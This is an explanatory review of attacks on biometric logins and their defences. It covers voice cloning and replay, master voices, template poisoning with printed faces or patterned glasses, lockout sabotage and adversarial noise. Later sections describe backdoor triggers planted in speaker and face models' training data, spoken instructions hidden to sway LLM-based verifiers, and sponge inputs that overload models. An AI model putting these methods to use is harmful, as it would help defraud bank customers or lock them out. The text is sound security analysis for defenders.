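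Later attacks were also much less effective when played through the air. According to Kamel and colleagues, a 2020 attack succeeded 98% of the time when submitted as an audio file but 50% of the time through a loudspeaker, and a 2025 attack dropped from 95.1% to 50%. They warn that their figures come from studies with different data and models, so small differences between attacks mean little. They also describe a 2023 attack in which attackers spoke through plastic pipes whose dimensions shifted the resonances of their voices towards the victim's. It worked 60% of the time when the attacker's natural pitch was close to the victim's. Because this attack uses no electronics, it leaves no traces of digital processing for a detector to find.

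### Copying the customer's voice

An attacker who has recordings of the customer does not need the optimisation. Human mimicry is the least effective way to copy a voice. In a 2013 study that Kamel and colleagues cite, professional impersonators raised FAR only from 9.0% to 11.6%. An attacker can copy the voice much more effectively by replaying a recording, using speech synthesis to turn text into the customer's voice, or using voice conversion to make another person's speech sound like the customer's.

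Replay attacks take the least skill. If a bank uses a fixed phrase such as "My Voice is my Password", one good recording of the customer saying it can be reused on every later call. Asking for a new phrase on each call would stop such a replay, but an attacker could still synthesise the new phrase in the customer's voice.

The 2019 ASVspoof challenge covered all three methods. In *ASVspoof 2019*, Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues (2019) simulated replays in 27 acoustic environments with nine combinations of recording distance and loudspeaker quality. The matcher made the most errors when the attacker had recorded the victim from within half a metre and played the recording through a perfect loudspeaker. Replayed and live speech overlapped completely in the features the matcher used. As with photographs of faces, a matcher trained to ignore recording conditions also ignores most of the differences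 between replayed and live speech.

Wang and colleagues assumed that synthetic and converted speech would be used against a remote login, such as telephone banking, and sent the fakes straight to the matcher. The matcher's equal error rate (EER) was 2.48% without spoofs. They then replaced the ordinary impostors with fakes from 13 programs, one program at a time. The table shows four of these programs, along with the EER of one of the organisers' two spoof detectors.

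| Fake speech | Matcher's EER | Detector's EER |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis that joins pieces of recorded speech | 64.52% | 0.00% |
| Neural synthesis with Tacotron and WaveRNN | 57.73% | 15.16% |
| Voice conversion with a moment-matching network | 46.78% | 26.15% |
| Conversion of a human speaker's voice with a variational autoencoder | 3.92% | 19.62% |

The strongest of these attacks produced the rise to over 50% that Bonastre and colleagues reported, while the weakest barely helped an impostor. The program that fooled the matcher most often was also the easiest for this detector to catch, probably because the detector had been trained on fakes from the same algorithm. A bank with both a matcher and a detector would therefore rank the attacks very differently from a bank with only a matcher.

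An EER above 50% means that the fakes tended to score higher than the customers' genuine recordings. This can happen because a template summarises several enrolment recordings, and a synthesiser trained on 200 of the victim's sentences may come closer to that summary than the victim's next sentence. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, an EER of 64.5% would put the average fake about 0.74 standard deviations above the average genuine recording. In the invented login, the fakes would average 5.71. At the usual threshold of 3.09, the login would accept 99.6% of them, compared with 97% of genuine attempts. The EER understates the danger because it is measured at a threshold so high that the login would reject most genuine attempts.

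### The newest spoofing challenge

Those fakes date from 2019, and their makers had 200 sentences from each victim. Newer programs need only a few seconds of speech. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports a later challenge in which 53 teams built defences against such programs. Nearly 2,000 speakers recorded themselves with their own equipment, whereas earlier editions used about 100 speakers in studio conditions. Seven of the 16 attacks in the final test were adversarial, meaning that their makers had altered the fake speech further to fool the detector, the matcher or both.

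In one part of the challenge, teams could train detectors only on the supplied data. The hardest attack for these detectors to catch was an old program that joins pieces of recorded speech, and the easiest were two recent cloning programs. In another part, teams could also use large models already trained on huge collections of ordinary speech. Detectors built on these models made far fewer errors, and most of them detected the old program's speech easily.

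They did much worse on recordings from elsewhere. Wang and colleagues gave four of the five best detectors 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake recordings from each of six collections:

| Collection | Range of EERs across the four detectors |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% to 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4% to 12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019, synthetic and converted speech | 16.3% to 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, synthetic and converted speech | 13.1% to 25.6% |
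| ASVspoof 2021, deepfakes | 10.6% to 14.9% |
| Celebrities and politicians, from the internet | 6.9% to 14.7% |

Detectors that performed well against recent fakes had trouble with fakes from 2019, even though the best entries in the 2019 challenge had equal error rates (EERs) as low as 0.2% on those attacks. Wang and colleagues conclude that detectors learn the peculiarities of particular datasets. A bank cannot assume that a detector with an EER of 3% in a challenge will do as well on its own calls.

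Compression also weakened the detectors, which performed worst on speech compressed by Encodec, a neural network, because such networks leave traces similar to those of a voice synthesiser. They performed second worst on speech with narrow-band compression, the kind telephone networks use. As more phones and calling apps adopt neural compression, detectors may start to mistake genuine customers' voices for synthetic ones.

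The threshold was also a problem for the detector that best separated real from fake speech. The detector gave scores between 0 and 1, but the organisers had fixed the threshold in advance at about −0.64, a value meant for log-likelihood ratios. In a bank's system, the detector would have accepted every recording at that threshold, fake or genuine. A simple conversion of the scores removed most of the problem.

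### Cloned voices against commercial systems

Many of the fakes in the challenges came from research software, but Kamel and colleagues also describe tests closer to what a criminal would do. In a 2026 study by Hong and others, voices cloned with the freely available program Bert-VITS2 got past speaker verifiers up to 82.7% of the time, even when the verifiers had strict thresholds. To match that rate in the invented login, clones would have to average 4.03, compared with 4.97 for the customers. In 2024, Jiang and others cloned voices from a single photograph of the victim's face, which gives some clues to the shape of the vocal tract. These clones often got past the voice checks of WeChat and Microsoft Azure, although a photograph cannot reveal a person's accent or habits of speech. In a 2025 study, sentences that mixed genuine and synthetic segments fooled both speaker recognition systems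 and human listeners.

These results are strong evidence that a matcher alone cannot keep out a good clone, but weaker evidence of how often a thief would succeed against a particular bank. Hong and others did little testing of clones on distorted or noisy lines, and the 2025 study did not test noisy conditions. Compression and jitter on a real call may lower a clone's score, but the challenge results suggest that compression also makes a clone harder to detect.

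In the best-known voice-cloning frauds, the cloned voice deceived a person and did not have to pass a speaker verifier. Kamel and colleagues cite three of these frauds as evidence that attacks on voice authentication have moved out of the laboratory: a British energy executive sent €220,000 to criminals in 2019 after hearing a cloned voice, a bank in the United Arab Emirates lost about $35 million in 2020, and a video call cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million in 2024. These cases show that criminals can obtain convincing clones and are willing to use them, but not that the clones would have fooled a verifier.

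Some newer verifiers connect a speech model to a large language model, which compares two recordings and states in words whether the speaker is the same. Kamel and colleagues warn in their survey that an attacker could hide spoken instructions in a recording to influence the answer. The attacker would then not need to sound like the customer. Researchers have only begun to study this attack, and the survey reports no success rates for it.

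### One voice for many accounts

A clone works against one customer. A master voice, like the master faces described earlier, is a recording designed to match as many people as possible, including people whose voices the attacker has never heard. An attacker could build one by gathering recordings of a stand-in group and minimising FakeBob's verification loss summed over all of them:

Σ max{t − S_i(x), −κ}.

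The margin κ also shifts the search toward people the recording does not yet match, because once the recording matches a person by κ, raising that person's score further does not lower the loss.

The number of people one voice can match depends on the angles between their templates. Suppose the login accepts a voice when its cosine similarity to a template is at least 0.3. If all the templates were perpendicular to each other, the squares of one voice's similarities to them would add up to at most 1. Each match would add at least 0.09 to that sum, so no voice could match more than 11 people.

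Real voices have more in common than that. Suppose that every template has a similarity of about 0.3 to some central direction. Two strangers' templates would have an average similarity of only about 0.09 (0.3 × 0.3). With 512 features, a voice whose template points in the central direction would match about half of all customers, even though strangers would match each other less than once in 100,000 comparisons and the login's FAR would look excellent.

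Designers can make this harder by subtracting the average voice from every template before comparing them, as Wang and colleagues did in their 2019 matcher. This removes the centre that everyone shares, but smaller groups, such as men or women, may still have their own centres. The attacker also has to find a sound that the extractor maps to the centre, and there may be no such sound that resembles speech.

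Several attacks already described suggest that the idea is realistic. Azure's open-set system gave an altered recording the intended name 34% of the time but one of the five enrolled names 57% of the time, so matching somebody was easier than matching a chosen victim. Habib and colleagues' attack, which they tried on voices and other traits, relies on the same similarity between people, since it aims for the region where most people's data overlap. Kamel and colleagues also describe a 2025 attack on logins with fixed phrases, in which one reusable noise pattern let attackers get in just over half the time with the wrong phrase and no recording of the victim.

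A master voice could be useful to an attacker even if it matched far fewer people than that. If it matched 2% of customers, trying it once on each of 1,000 accounts would open about 20, and one failed attempt would not lock any of the others. The bank could compare each caller's voice with those of recent callers to other accounts, looking for one voice used to claim many identities. This comparison is open-set identification, so searching many callers risks false matches.

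## Corrupting the template: one attack, both violations

A cloned or master voice doesn't change the customer's template, so the attacker needs the recording again on every call. If the attacker can change the template, the login may start accepting the attacker's own face or voice, without any fake, and may also stop recognising the customer. Many logins update templates with samples they have recently accepted, so the attacker can change a template without breaking into the database. In the taxonomy, this is a causative attack, usually targeted, and it can violate integrity, availability or both.

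### How a login updates its templates

People age, grow beards and buy new glasses, so a template made at enrolment slowly stops resembling them. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic) describes how two products dealt with this in about 2017. Apple's Face ID could add a new sample to the template after a successful login, or after a failed one if the user promptly entered the right passcode. Windows Hello required the user to re-enter a PIN or password before it updated the template.

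Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012), in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, analysed a simple face login that updates itself without asking. It averages the features of n pictures into a template c. When it is confident enough that a new sample x comes from the same person, it replaces the template with

c + (x − c)/n.

With five pictures (n = 5), the template moves a fifth of the way towards the new sample. The designer can keep n fixed, or add 1 to it at each update so that every new sample counts for less than the one before.

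The login uses two thresholds. It lets the user in if x lies within a distance R of the template, but it updates the template only if x lies within a smaller distance d. To keep impostors' samples out of the template, designers make the update threshold very conservative, typically with a false accept rate (FAR) of zero in testing (Roli, 2012, *Why template self-update should work in biometric authentication systems?*).

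That works against ordinary impostors, who have no control over where their samples fall. An attacker can choose the samples:

1. The attacker finds a picture of the victim, perhaps on a social network, and uses it to estimate the template.
2. The attacker designs a fake face whose features lie on the line from the template to the attacker's own face, at a distance d from the template, and prints it.
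3. The attacker shows the print to the camera and claims to be the victim. The login accepts it, and the template moves towards the attacker's face by d/n.
4. The attacker designs the next fake from the template's new position, and continues until the login accepts the attacker's own face.

Each fake closely resembles the face on file at that moment, so no single update looks suspicious. If D is the distance from the original template to the attacker's face, replacing the template completely takes about nD/d fakes when n is fixed. When n grows, it takes at least n(e^(D/d) − 1) fakes, the same exponential growth as for the network monitor that never discards old data.

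### Which violation comes first

An invented example with a single feature shows how the two violations are related. The victim's face is at 0 and the attacker's is at 1. The template averages five pictures, n stays fixed, and d is 0.2, so each fake moves the template by 0.2/5 = 0.04. After 25 fakes it sits on the attacker's face. (If n grew with each update, the attacker would need at least 737.)

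Suppose the login accepts anyone within R = 0.6 of the template. After 10 fakes the template is at 0.40, which is 0.60 from the attacker, so the login accepts the attacker's own face. It also keeps accepting the victim until step 16. With R = 0.3, the login first refuses the victim, from step 8, and accepts the attacker only from step 18.

| Fakes shown | Position of template | Accepted if R = 0.6 | Accepted if R = 0.3 |
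|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Victim | Victim |
| 8 | 0.32 | Victim | Neither |
| 10 | 0.40 | Both | Neither |
| 16 | 0.64 | Attacker | Neither |
| 18 | 0.72 | Attacker | Attacker |
| 25 | 1.00 | Attacker | Attacker |

In general, let m be the distance the template has moved. The login accepts the attacker once m reaches D − R, and refuses the victim once m exceeds R. The attacker therefore gets in first if D − R is less than R, which means

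R > D/2.

If R is more than half of D, the distance between the two people, the login accepts both of them while the template crosses a stretch of length 2R − D. If R is less than half of D, the login accepts neither of them over a stretch of length D − 2R. The update distance d and the number of pictures n determine how many fakes the attack takes, but not which of these cases occurs. A stricter update threshold therefore delays both violations without changing their order.

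The attacker can also stop early. With R = 0.6, a thief could stop after 10 fakes and share the account with a customer who notices nothing, which violates only integrity. With R = 0.3, a saboteur could stop after eight fakes and violate only availability. A thief at this stricter threshold would have to get through ten steps during which the customer cannot log in, and a customer who complains or enrols again would undo the attack. The stricter threshold therefore helps the bank detect the theft, but only because it locks the customer out.

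A saboteur could move the template 0.64 in a direction where nobody's face lies, which would lock out the victim even at R = 0.6 without letting anyone else in.

Real samples vary, so the chances of acceptance change gradually as the template moves. If the two people's samples vary equally, the login accepts both equally often when the template is halfway between them. An acceptance rate well above 50% at that point corresponds to the attacker getting in before the victim is refused, and a rate well below 50% corresponds to the reverse.

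### Experiments on faces

In the simulation by Roli and colleagues, the login system averaged each user's five most recently accepted pictures. It compared faces using principal component analysis, an older method that describes each face as a mixture of standard patterns. An attacker with perfect knowledge knew the victim's template, the feature extraction, the update rule and both thresholds. An attacker with limited knowledge knew all of these except the template, but had a picture close enough to it to pass the update threshold.

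In both cases FAR was high after about half the fakes, and the genuine acceptance rate (GAR) fell quickly. Limited knowledge slowed the attack but did not stop it. Roli and colleagues show a sequence of 14 fakes with limited knowledge, and Russu (2017), in *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, shows a sequence of nine with perfect knowledge. However, each curve is for a single attacker and victim, and some faces are much more similar than others.

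The 2012 experiment is better evidence of what usually happens. Biggio and colleagues took 60 webcam pictures of each of 40 people and simulated all 1,560 pairings of attacker and victim, assuming the attacker had perfect knowledge. Each template was the average of ten pictures, and n stayed fixed. For each user, they set the acceptance threshold at a FAR of 1% and the update threshold at a FAR of 0%.

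| Fakes shown | Attacker's own face accepted | Victim accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1% | Varies widely, below 50% for several users |
| 5 | 10% to 20% | Almost as often as before |
| 10 | Near 50% for most victims | Much less often for most victims |

After five fakes, the attacker's chances had risen at least tenfold, and few victims would have noticed anything. After ten, the login accepted the attacker much more often than the victim. Most attacks needed 10 to 20 fakes to replace the template completely. When the researchers halved the number of enrolment pictures, the attack took half as many fakes, as the formula predicts. Letting n grow made complete replacement much slower, but FAR still rose significantly within the first few fakes.

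In normal use, most users' templates never changed, because their own pictures rarely matched closely enough to pass the strict update threshold. The login system therefore gained little from being able to update templates, but it remained open to fakes designed to pass the threshold.

Roli and colleagues suggest storing several templates per user to reduce how often the victim is refused. This makes sense because an attacker who replaces one template leaves the others in place, but it does not keep the attacker out. *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013) shows that the attack could also succeed against several templates per user, against other matchers and with more realistic knowledge. A victim who can still log in has no reason to complain, so reducing the availability violation may make the integrity violation harder to notice.

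In the invented example, suppose the login stores every sample that passes the update threshold and compares each new face with the nearest one on file. The attacker submits a fake at 0.2, then another at 0.4, which is within 0.2 of the stored fake. With R = 0.6, the login now accepts the attacker's own face, after two fakes instead of ten. With R = 0.3, the attacker needs four fakes instead of 18. The login never refuses the victim, because the victim's original pictures are still on file.

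Researchers have attacked other designs in similar ways. *LOPA* is a poisoning attack on fingerprint logins that update themselves. In *Fishy Faces*, Garofalo, Rimmer and colleagues attacked a face login that trains a classifier on templates. Adding a single crafted picture to the training data made the login less reliable.

### Poisoning a template in person

The attack with printed faces assumes that a print can fool the camera. If it can, the attacker can log in with a print of the victim and has little need to poison the template. Poisoning would still spare the attacker from carrying a fake on later visits, but Lovisotto and colleagues considered the assumption unrealistic. They designed an attack for someone who has to appear in front of the camera in person, and who has one photograph of the victim but has never seen the template.

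The attacker wears glasses with patterned frames. A program adjusts the colours of the frames so that the feature extractor places the attacker's face closer to the victim's, using only smooth patterns that a printer can reproduce. The program saves many intermediate designs, from a weak disguise to a strong one. The attacker starts with a design just strong enough for the login to accept. Each accepted sample moves the acceptance boundary towards the attacker's real face, so the next design can be weaker, and eventually the attacker needs no glasses. To choose designs without triggering a lockout, the attacker rehearses on other people's pictures. Designs chosen this way passed at least 79% of the time.

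The researchers tested the attack on 1,000 pairs of people, with ten enrolment pictures per victim and three neural feature extractors. Their logins never discarded old samples and used the same threshold for updating as for acceptance, which they describe as the usual choice in current products. They counted an attack as successful once the login accepted more than half of the pictures of the attacker without glasses. The ranges below cover the three extractors.

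| How the login compares a new face | Success after 1 fake | After 3 fakes | After 10 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the average of stored samples | 1% to 4% | 9% to 20% | 77% to 97% |
| With a support vector machine | 6% to 9% | 35% to 54% | 81% to 94% |
| With the nearest stored sample | 38% to 61% | 93% to 98% | 95% to 100% |

As in the invented example, comparing against the nearest sample was by far the weakest design. When the login also gave recent samples more weight, a single fake was enough for 86% to 98% of pairs. Designers might add this weighting to keep up with changes in the user, but it also makes the login adapt faster to an attacker.

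The victims' false reject rate (FRR) hardly changed. Lovisotto and colleagues report that in the 2013 study by Biggio and others, FRR had passed 40% after five fakes and 90% after ten. They attribute the difference mainly to that study's smaller templates, made from five pictures, and to its policy of discarding old samples.

The condition R > D/2 supports the same conclusion. One of the extractors, ResNet-50, produced vectors of length 1. Two such vectors at right angles, a rough model for unrelated faces, are 1.41 apart. The login that compared faces with the average accepted any face within 0.923 of it, which is more than half that distance (0.71), so the attacker should get in well before the victim has any trouble logging in.

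These success rates are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve. The researchers added the glasses to photographs digitally instead of having people wear them, and the attacker knew the exact feature extractor. When the attacker designed the glasses on a different extractor, only 5% to 30% of attacks succeeded within ten fakes. Even in that test, the attacker had first tried designs on the login's own extractor to learn which would pass.

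### Detecting a template that moves

A bank could watch for a rise in refusals. Lovisotto and colleagues trace this defence to *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. It can catch an attack in which the victim loses access before the attacker gains it, but it fails when R is more than D/2, because the attacker can then gain access and stop before any refusals begin.

Another defence, called template sanitization, monitors the template itself. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Adversarial biometric recognition*, and Russu also describes it. The login keeps a copy of the template from k updates ago. If the current template has moved further than a set limit from that copy, the login restores the old version and can alert an administrator. In Russu's simulation, this stopped the attack after four fakes.

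The limit has to be smaller than kd/n, the distance the attack moves the template in k updates. In the invented example, four fakes move the template 0.16, so a limit of 0.15 would catch them. Russu concedes that an attacker could evade the check by taking smaller steps, but expects this to require many more fakes. Whether it does depends on the limit. With a limit of 0.15, the attacker could move the template 0.0375 at a time and get in after 11 fakes instead of ten. Forcing the attacker to use 20 fakes would take a limit of 0.08, which would also halve the speed at which the template could follow a real change in the customer's face.

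Lovisotto and colleagues also object that sanitization relies on legitimate updates being fairly random, whereas a new beard moves every later picture in much the same direction. They therefore tested their own detector on legitimate changes as well as attacks. The detector finds the direction from the template to each new sample and computes the cosine similarity between consecutive directions. Poisoned samples all lie towards the attacker's face, so their directions should be unusually similar.

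The researchers compared the attacks with more than a million legitimate updates, grouped by the type of change: age, pose, facial hair or glasses. The detector's equal error rate (EER) was around 7% for most types and up to about 14% for glasses. With the threshold set at the EER for all types combined, the detector caught over 99% of attacks at the second injected sample, when the login still accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's own pictures. The EER is calculated from pairs of updates throughout each attack, so the first pair must be easier to recognise than later ones.

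A false alarm here does less harm than a false reject, because the customer still gets in and loses only an update. At that threshold, the login would discard roughly one legitimate update in 13. Customers who have started wearing glasses would lose the most updates, though they need them most, and some might later be refused because their templates were out of date.

The detector also needs two samples, because it compares consecutive updates. If the login compares faces with the nearest stored sample, one fake could already be enough to let the attacker in. The detector might also miss the pattern if the victim logs in between two of the attacker's visits, because the fakes would no longer be consecutive. Asking for a PIN before each update, as Windows Hello did, avoids both problems unless the attacker knows the PIN, but it makes biometric login less convenient.

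### Backdoors in the model itself

Attackers can also interfere before a template exists. Kamel and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Li and others changed labels in a speaker model's training data, then mixed the attacker's recordings with the victim's at enrolment. The attack succeeded up to 90% of the time. Kamel and colleagues doubt that the attack is practical, because it required control over half of the ten enrolment recordings, and real systems usually take only one to three.

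An attacker who plants a backdoor in the training data doesn't have to touch any customer's template. They add a signal, called a trigger, to some training examples and label them all as one person, the target. The model learns to associate the trigger with the target, and otherwise learns normally. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) gives the example of a face recognition model with make-up as its trigger. The model recognises the attacker correctly without the make-up, but mistakes them for the target when they wear it.

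A backdoor normally violates integrity alone. Poisoning meant to make a whole model useless lowers its accuracy, and a defence such as RONI ("reject on negative impact") looks for training examples that have this effect. A good backdoor causes almost no loss of accuracy.

In *GDBACK*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) built a trigger that is hard to hear. They pass speech through a filter that leaves the loudness of every frequency unchanged but delays some frequencies more than others. With their settings, the delay works out to about 12 milliseconds for sound at 4,000 hertz, and less than one millisecond for sound at least 1,000 hertz above or below that. An automatic transcriber got 6.7% of words wrong in the altered speech, compared with 6.5% in the original.

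The researchers altered and relabelled 5% of the training recordings for three kinds of speaker model on two collections of speech, each with 251 speakers. The models then identified other people's altered speech as the target's 97% of the time on average, and at least 94.7% of the time in every test. On ordinary speech, the largest drop in accuracy was 0.85 percentage points, and four of the six poisoned models were slightly more accurate than the clean ones. Testers were unlikely to find the trigger by chance, because moving the delay from 4,000 to 3,500 hertz reduced the attack's success rate to below 1%.

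These models perform closed-set identification, in which every speaker, including the target, is in the training data. A bank's customers usually enrol after the developer has trained the extractor, so the attacker cannot label any training recordings with a future customer's name.

*Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (Fortier, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much protection this gives. The triggers were clicks from everyday objects, such as pens and keyboards, added digitally to the recordings. In closed-set identification with 5,994 speakers, a click in 0.85% of the training segments made the model name the target 97.5% of the time. Accuracy on clean speech was 92.14%, compared with 92.17% for a clean model. With 50 targets, each with its own click, average success fell to between 60% and 69%.

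For verification, the researchers chose targets from the training data whose voices resembled those of enrolled victims. If the two voices are similar enough, a click that makes the model mistake the attacker for the target may also get the attacker into the victim's account. This worked over 90% of the time for several pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.80, but such pairs were rare and some still failed. When targets were fixed in advance, success rates were mostly below 20%. In either case, the EER on clean speech rose only from 2.38% to about 2.6%, so the bank would have little reason to suspect the model.

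The 97% success rates are therefore weak evidence about the risk to a bank whose customers enrol later. They are more relevant to a system that trains directly on its own users, such as an office lock that recognises a fixed group of employees.

Finding an unknown trigger is difficult even for someone who suspects one exists. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) searched a compromised face model for triggers such as green sunglasses or a red hat. Their method included the right object among its five best guesses 74% of the time, compared with 56% for trying every candidate.

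Defenders can instead filter every input, which does not require knowing the trigger, but this can harm genuine users more than the attacker. When Xiong and colleagues removed all sound above 3,400 hertz, two of the three models correctly recognised fewer than 14% of ordinary recordings, yet the attack still succeeded more than 96% of the time. The filter removes the frequencies that the trigger delays most, so these models may have been identifying almost any muffled voice as the target. Gentler filters that disturbed the timing of the sound left normal accuracy largely intact but hardly affected the backdoor.

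## Refusing the genuine user: lockouts, overload and spoiled training

An attacker can keep a customer out without copying the customer's voice or corrupting a template. Most logins limit failed attempts, so the attacker can fail on purpose until the login stops accepting them. The attacker might also interfere with the customer's call, send inputs that take a long time to process, or spoil the data a model learns from. The arithmetic of lockouts is simple, but many measurements of overload and spoiled training come from other systems, such as language models and spam filters.

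### Locking an account by failing

Banks limit failed attempts to hold down false accepts. The invented voice login has a false accept rate (FAR) of 0.1%. If an impostor could try 100 unrelated voices on one account, and the attempts erred independently, the chance that at least one got in would be

1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5%.

If the account locks after five failures, the chance falls to 0.5%. The other 99.5% of the time, all five attempts fail and the customer loses access.

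| Failures before the account locks | Chance that an impostor gets in first | Chance that the account locks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 95.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 90.5% |

The two chances in each row add up to 100%, so no limit can make both small. A higher limit helps the thief, while the saboteur only has to make more calls. With a limit of five, a better matcher slightly helps the saboteur, because at a FAR of 0.01% the account would lock 99.95% of the time.

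Without an attacker, the limit would rarely affect customers. At a false reject rate (FRR) of 3%, five independent attempts by a customer would all fail about once in 41 million times. Real failures are not independent, because a customer with a heavy cold may fail every time. Accidental lockouts would still be rare, but a saboteur can cause one with five phone calls.

How the bank counts failures also matters. NIST recommends disregarding earlier failures once the user logs in successfully. This makes sabotage harder, because all five failures must fall between two consecutive successful logins by the customer. But it gives a patient thief more chances. Someone who tried four new voices a day on the account of a customer who logged in daily would never reach the limit, and would have a 77% chance of getting in within a year (1 − 0.999^1460).

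### What the standards allow

The current edition of NIST's authentication rules, SP 800-63B-4 (July 2025), sets a general limit of 100 consecutive failures. The operator must then disable that method of logging in until the user registers it again. NIST chose 100 to balance the chance of a correct guess against the need for account recovery. For biometrics, it has separate limits, which are higher if the system has a spoof detector that meets NIST's requirements:

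| Consecutive failures without spoof detection | With spoof detection | What the login must do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | Impose a wait of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt |
| 50 | 100 | Disable biometric login and offer another factor, if one is available |

Five failures therefore cause a delay, not a lockout. With the shortest permitted waits, a saboteur would need about 22 minutes to disable a login without spoof detection and 45 minutes to disable one with it. These limits are maximums, and an operator who sets lower ones lets a saboteur disable the login sooner.

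The FIDO Alliance sets different limits for different products. Its biometric requirements allow at most five transactions for software that checks a remote applicant's face against an identity document. For authenticators, such as phones and security keys, they refer to a separate set of rules. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Authenticator Security Requirements* (2026), in a draft from May, limit the probability that a brute-force attack succeeds within t days. At the lowest certification level, the limit is

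P(t) ≤ max(0.017, (24t + 16)/10,000).

For biometrics, the rules are based on an attacker who can bring an unlimited number of friends to try their own faces or fingers. FAR multiplied by the number of permitted attempts must not exceed 0.017 for the first 6.4 days, or for 12.8 days at the next two levels. A device with a FAR of 1 in 10,000 could allow 170 attempts in that time. One with the invented login's FAR could allow only 17, so a saboteur could block it with a tenth as many failures.

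The FIDO Alliance considers these limits "way too lax" and says it chose them to accommodate the PIN settings of certain phones. It recommends allowing three failures without penalty, then imposing a 30-second wait that doubles after each further failure. Alternatively, it suggests switching to another factor after the sixteenth failure.

Doubling the wait after each failure slows sabotage. By the ninth failure, the attacker has waited about half an hour, and the customer must then wait another half hour. To keep the customer out longer, the attacker has to fail again after that wait ends but before the customer gets in.

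### Protecting customers from lockouts

NIST lists several optional measures that make it harder for an attacker to lock out the genuine user. An operator can require a test that distinguishes people from bots before each attempt. This would hinder someone trying to lock thousands of accounts, but not someone targeting a single customer. The operator can also lengthen the wait between attempts as failures accumulate, from 30 seconds up to an hour. But if the wait applies to the whole account, it also delays the customer.

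A third option is to look at the context of each attempt, such as its network address, location, timing and browser details. A bank could then block further attempts from an unfamiliar device and still accept them from the customer's usual phone. This addresses the problem more directly, because a stranger's failures no longer count against the customer. It works less well when the customer is travelling or has just bought a new phone.

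Where the comparison takes place probably matters more than any of these measures. NIST requires a physical device alongside the biometric, and recommends comparing samples on the user's own device because central systems can be attacked on a larger scale. A saboteur would then need to get hold of the customer's phone to use up the allowed login attempts, whereas in telephone banking the customer's account details may be enough.

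NIST also requires operators to offer a non-biometric alternative, so a customer who can't use the biometric login should still be able to reach the account. That reduces the harm from a lockout, but it may help a thief who has learned the customer's PIN, since the thief can fail the biometric check on purpose and be asked for the PIN instead.

### Interfering with the customer's own attempt

An attacker can also make the matcher itself refuse the customer. In the invented login, genuine scores average 4.97 and the threshold is 3.09. Interference that lowered every genuine score by 1.88 would raise FRR from 3% to 50%, and a drop of 3.5 would raise it to 95%. An attempt limit makes this worse because a locked account stays locked after the interference stops. At an FRR of 95%, a customer who tried five times would lock their own account about 77% of the time, even if the failures were independent.

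In Chen and colleagues' experiment, loud white noise alone was enough to make a speaker recognition system reject 97% of genuine recordings. But a customer would hear noise that loud and could call again from somewhere quieter.

A faint, optimised signal would be harder to notice. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, explain that such signals can cause false rejects as well as false accepts, often while the speech has more than 1,000 times the power of the added noise. To cause a false reject, an attacker who knows the model starts with the customer's speech x and repeatedly applies

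x ← Π(x − α sign(∇S(x))).

Here S is the score against the customer's template, α is the size of each step, and Π trims any change that exceeds a fixed limit. The search works like FakeBob's, except that it lowers the score and the attacker can calculate the gradient ∇S directly instead of estimating it from queries.

The attacker has to alter the customer's speech before it reaches the bank, for instance through malicious software on the customer's phone. Such software could also cut off the call, so adding the faint signal would be worth the extra trouble only to an attacker who wanted the refusals to look like ordinary errors.

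There is little evidence on how many customers such an attack could keep out. When Bai and colleagues examined how well existing defences work, they reported the equal error rate (EER), which rises whether an attack raises impostors' scores or lowers genuine users' scores. The EER therefore doesn't show how many genuine users a bank would refuse at its own threshold.

Their own defence passes every recording through a small neural network that adds noise designed to disrupt the attacker's signal and preserve the speaker's identity. This step takes about 0.014 seconds per second of speech. Earlier defences that clean the sound in many steps are much slower, and they delay every customer because they process every call.

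### Inputs that take too long to process

Some attackers cause such delays deliberately with sponge examples, inputs that slow a model down, usually without changing its answer. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) summarises the research that introduced them, in which sponge examples made language models use roughly 30 times the usual energy and time when the attacker knew the models' internals. A single sponge input also increased a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

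*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these attacks with ordinary flooding, in which an attacker overwhelms a service with too many requests or oversized ones. A sponge input can be normal in size and arrive alone, so filters that limit traffic may let it through.

Many of these attacks exploit a stage where the amount of computation depends on the input's content. An object detector, for example, proposes many overlapping boxes around possible objects, then compares them to remove duplicates. Ten boxes make 45 pairs, and 1,000 make 499,500. A face login system also has to find a face before matching it, so a picture full of false faces might slow it in the same way. The matching stage is harder to slow down if it always receives one cropped face of fixed size, because its computation then hardly varies.

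Speaker verifiers that use a large language model are probably more exposed to overload, because an attacker might make the model generate a very long answer. Gu and colleagues cite a report that one harmless-looking prompt made a reasoning model produce tens of thousands of tokens, the pieces of text these models generate.

Slowing a model does not always make the service fail. Gu and colleagues list several factors that determine the outcome, including how much spare time the system has, whether delays accumulate in a queue, and what the system does with a late answer. Suppose a server receives six login attempts a second and normally spends 0.1 seconds on each, so it is busy 60% of the time. If 3% of the inputs take 30 times as long, the average rises to 0.187 seconds. The server then receives 1.12 seconds of work every second, so the queue grows and genuine users wait longer and longer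 for as long as the attack continues.

If the server stops working on any input after 0.5 seconds, it is busy only 67% of the time and the attack fails. The bank must then decide what to do with unfinished attempts. Refusing them all would turn away any genuine users whose recordings are unusually slow to process, and sending them to staff might only move the queue there.

The limit also has to come before the step that takes the most computation. A face detector saves work by keeping only the 100 most promising boxes before comparing them, but not by comparing all 1,000 and then reporting only the best face.

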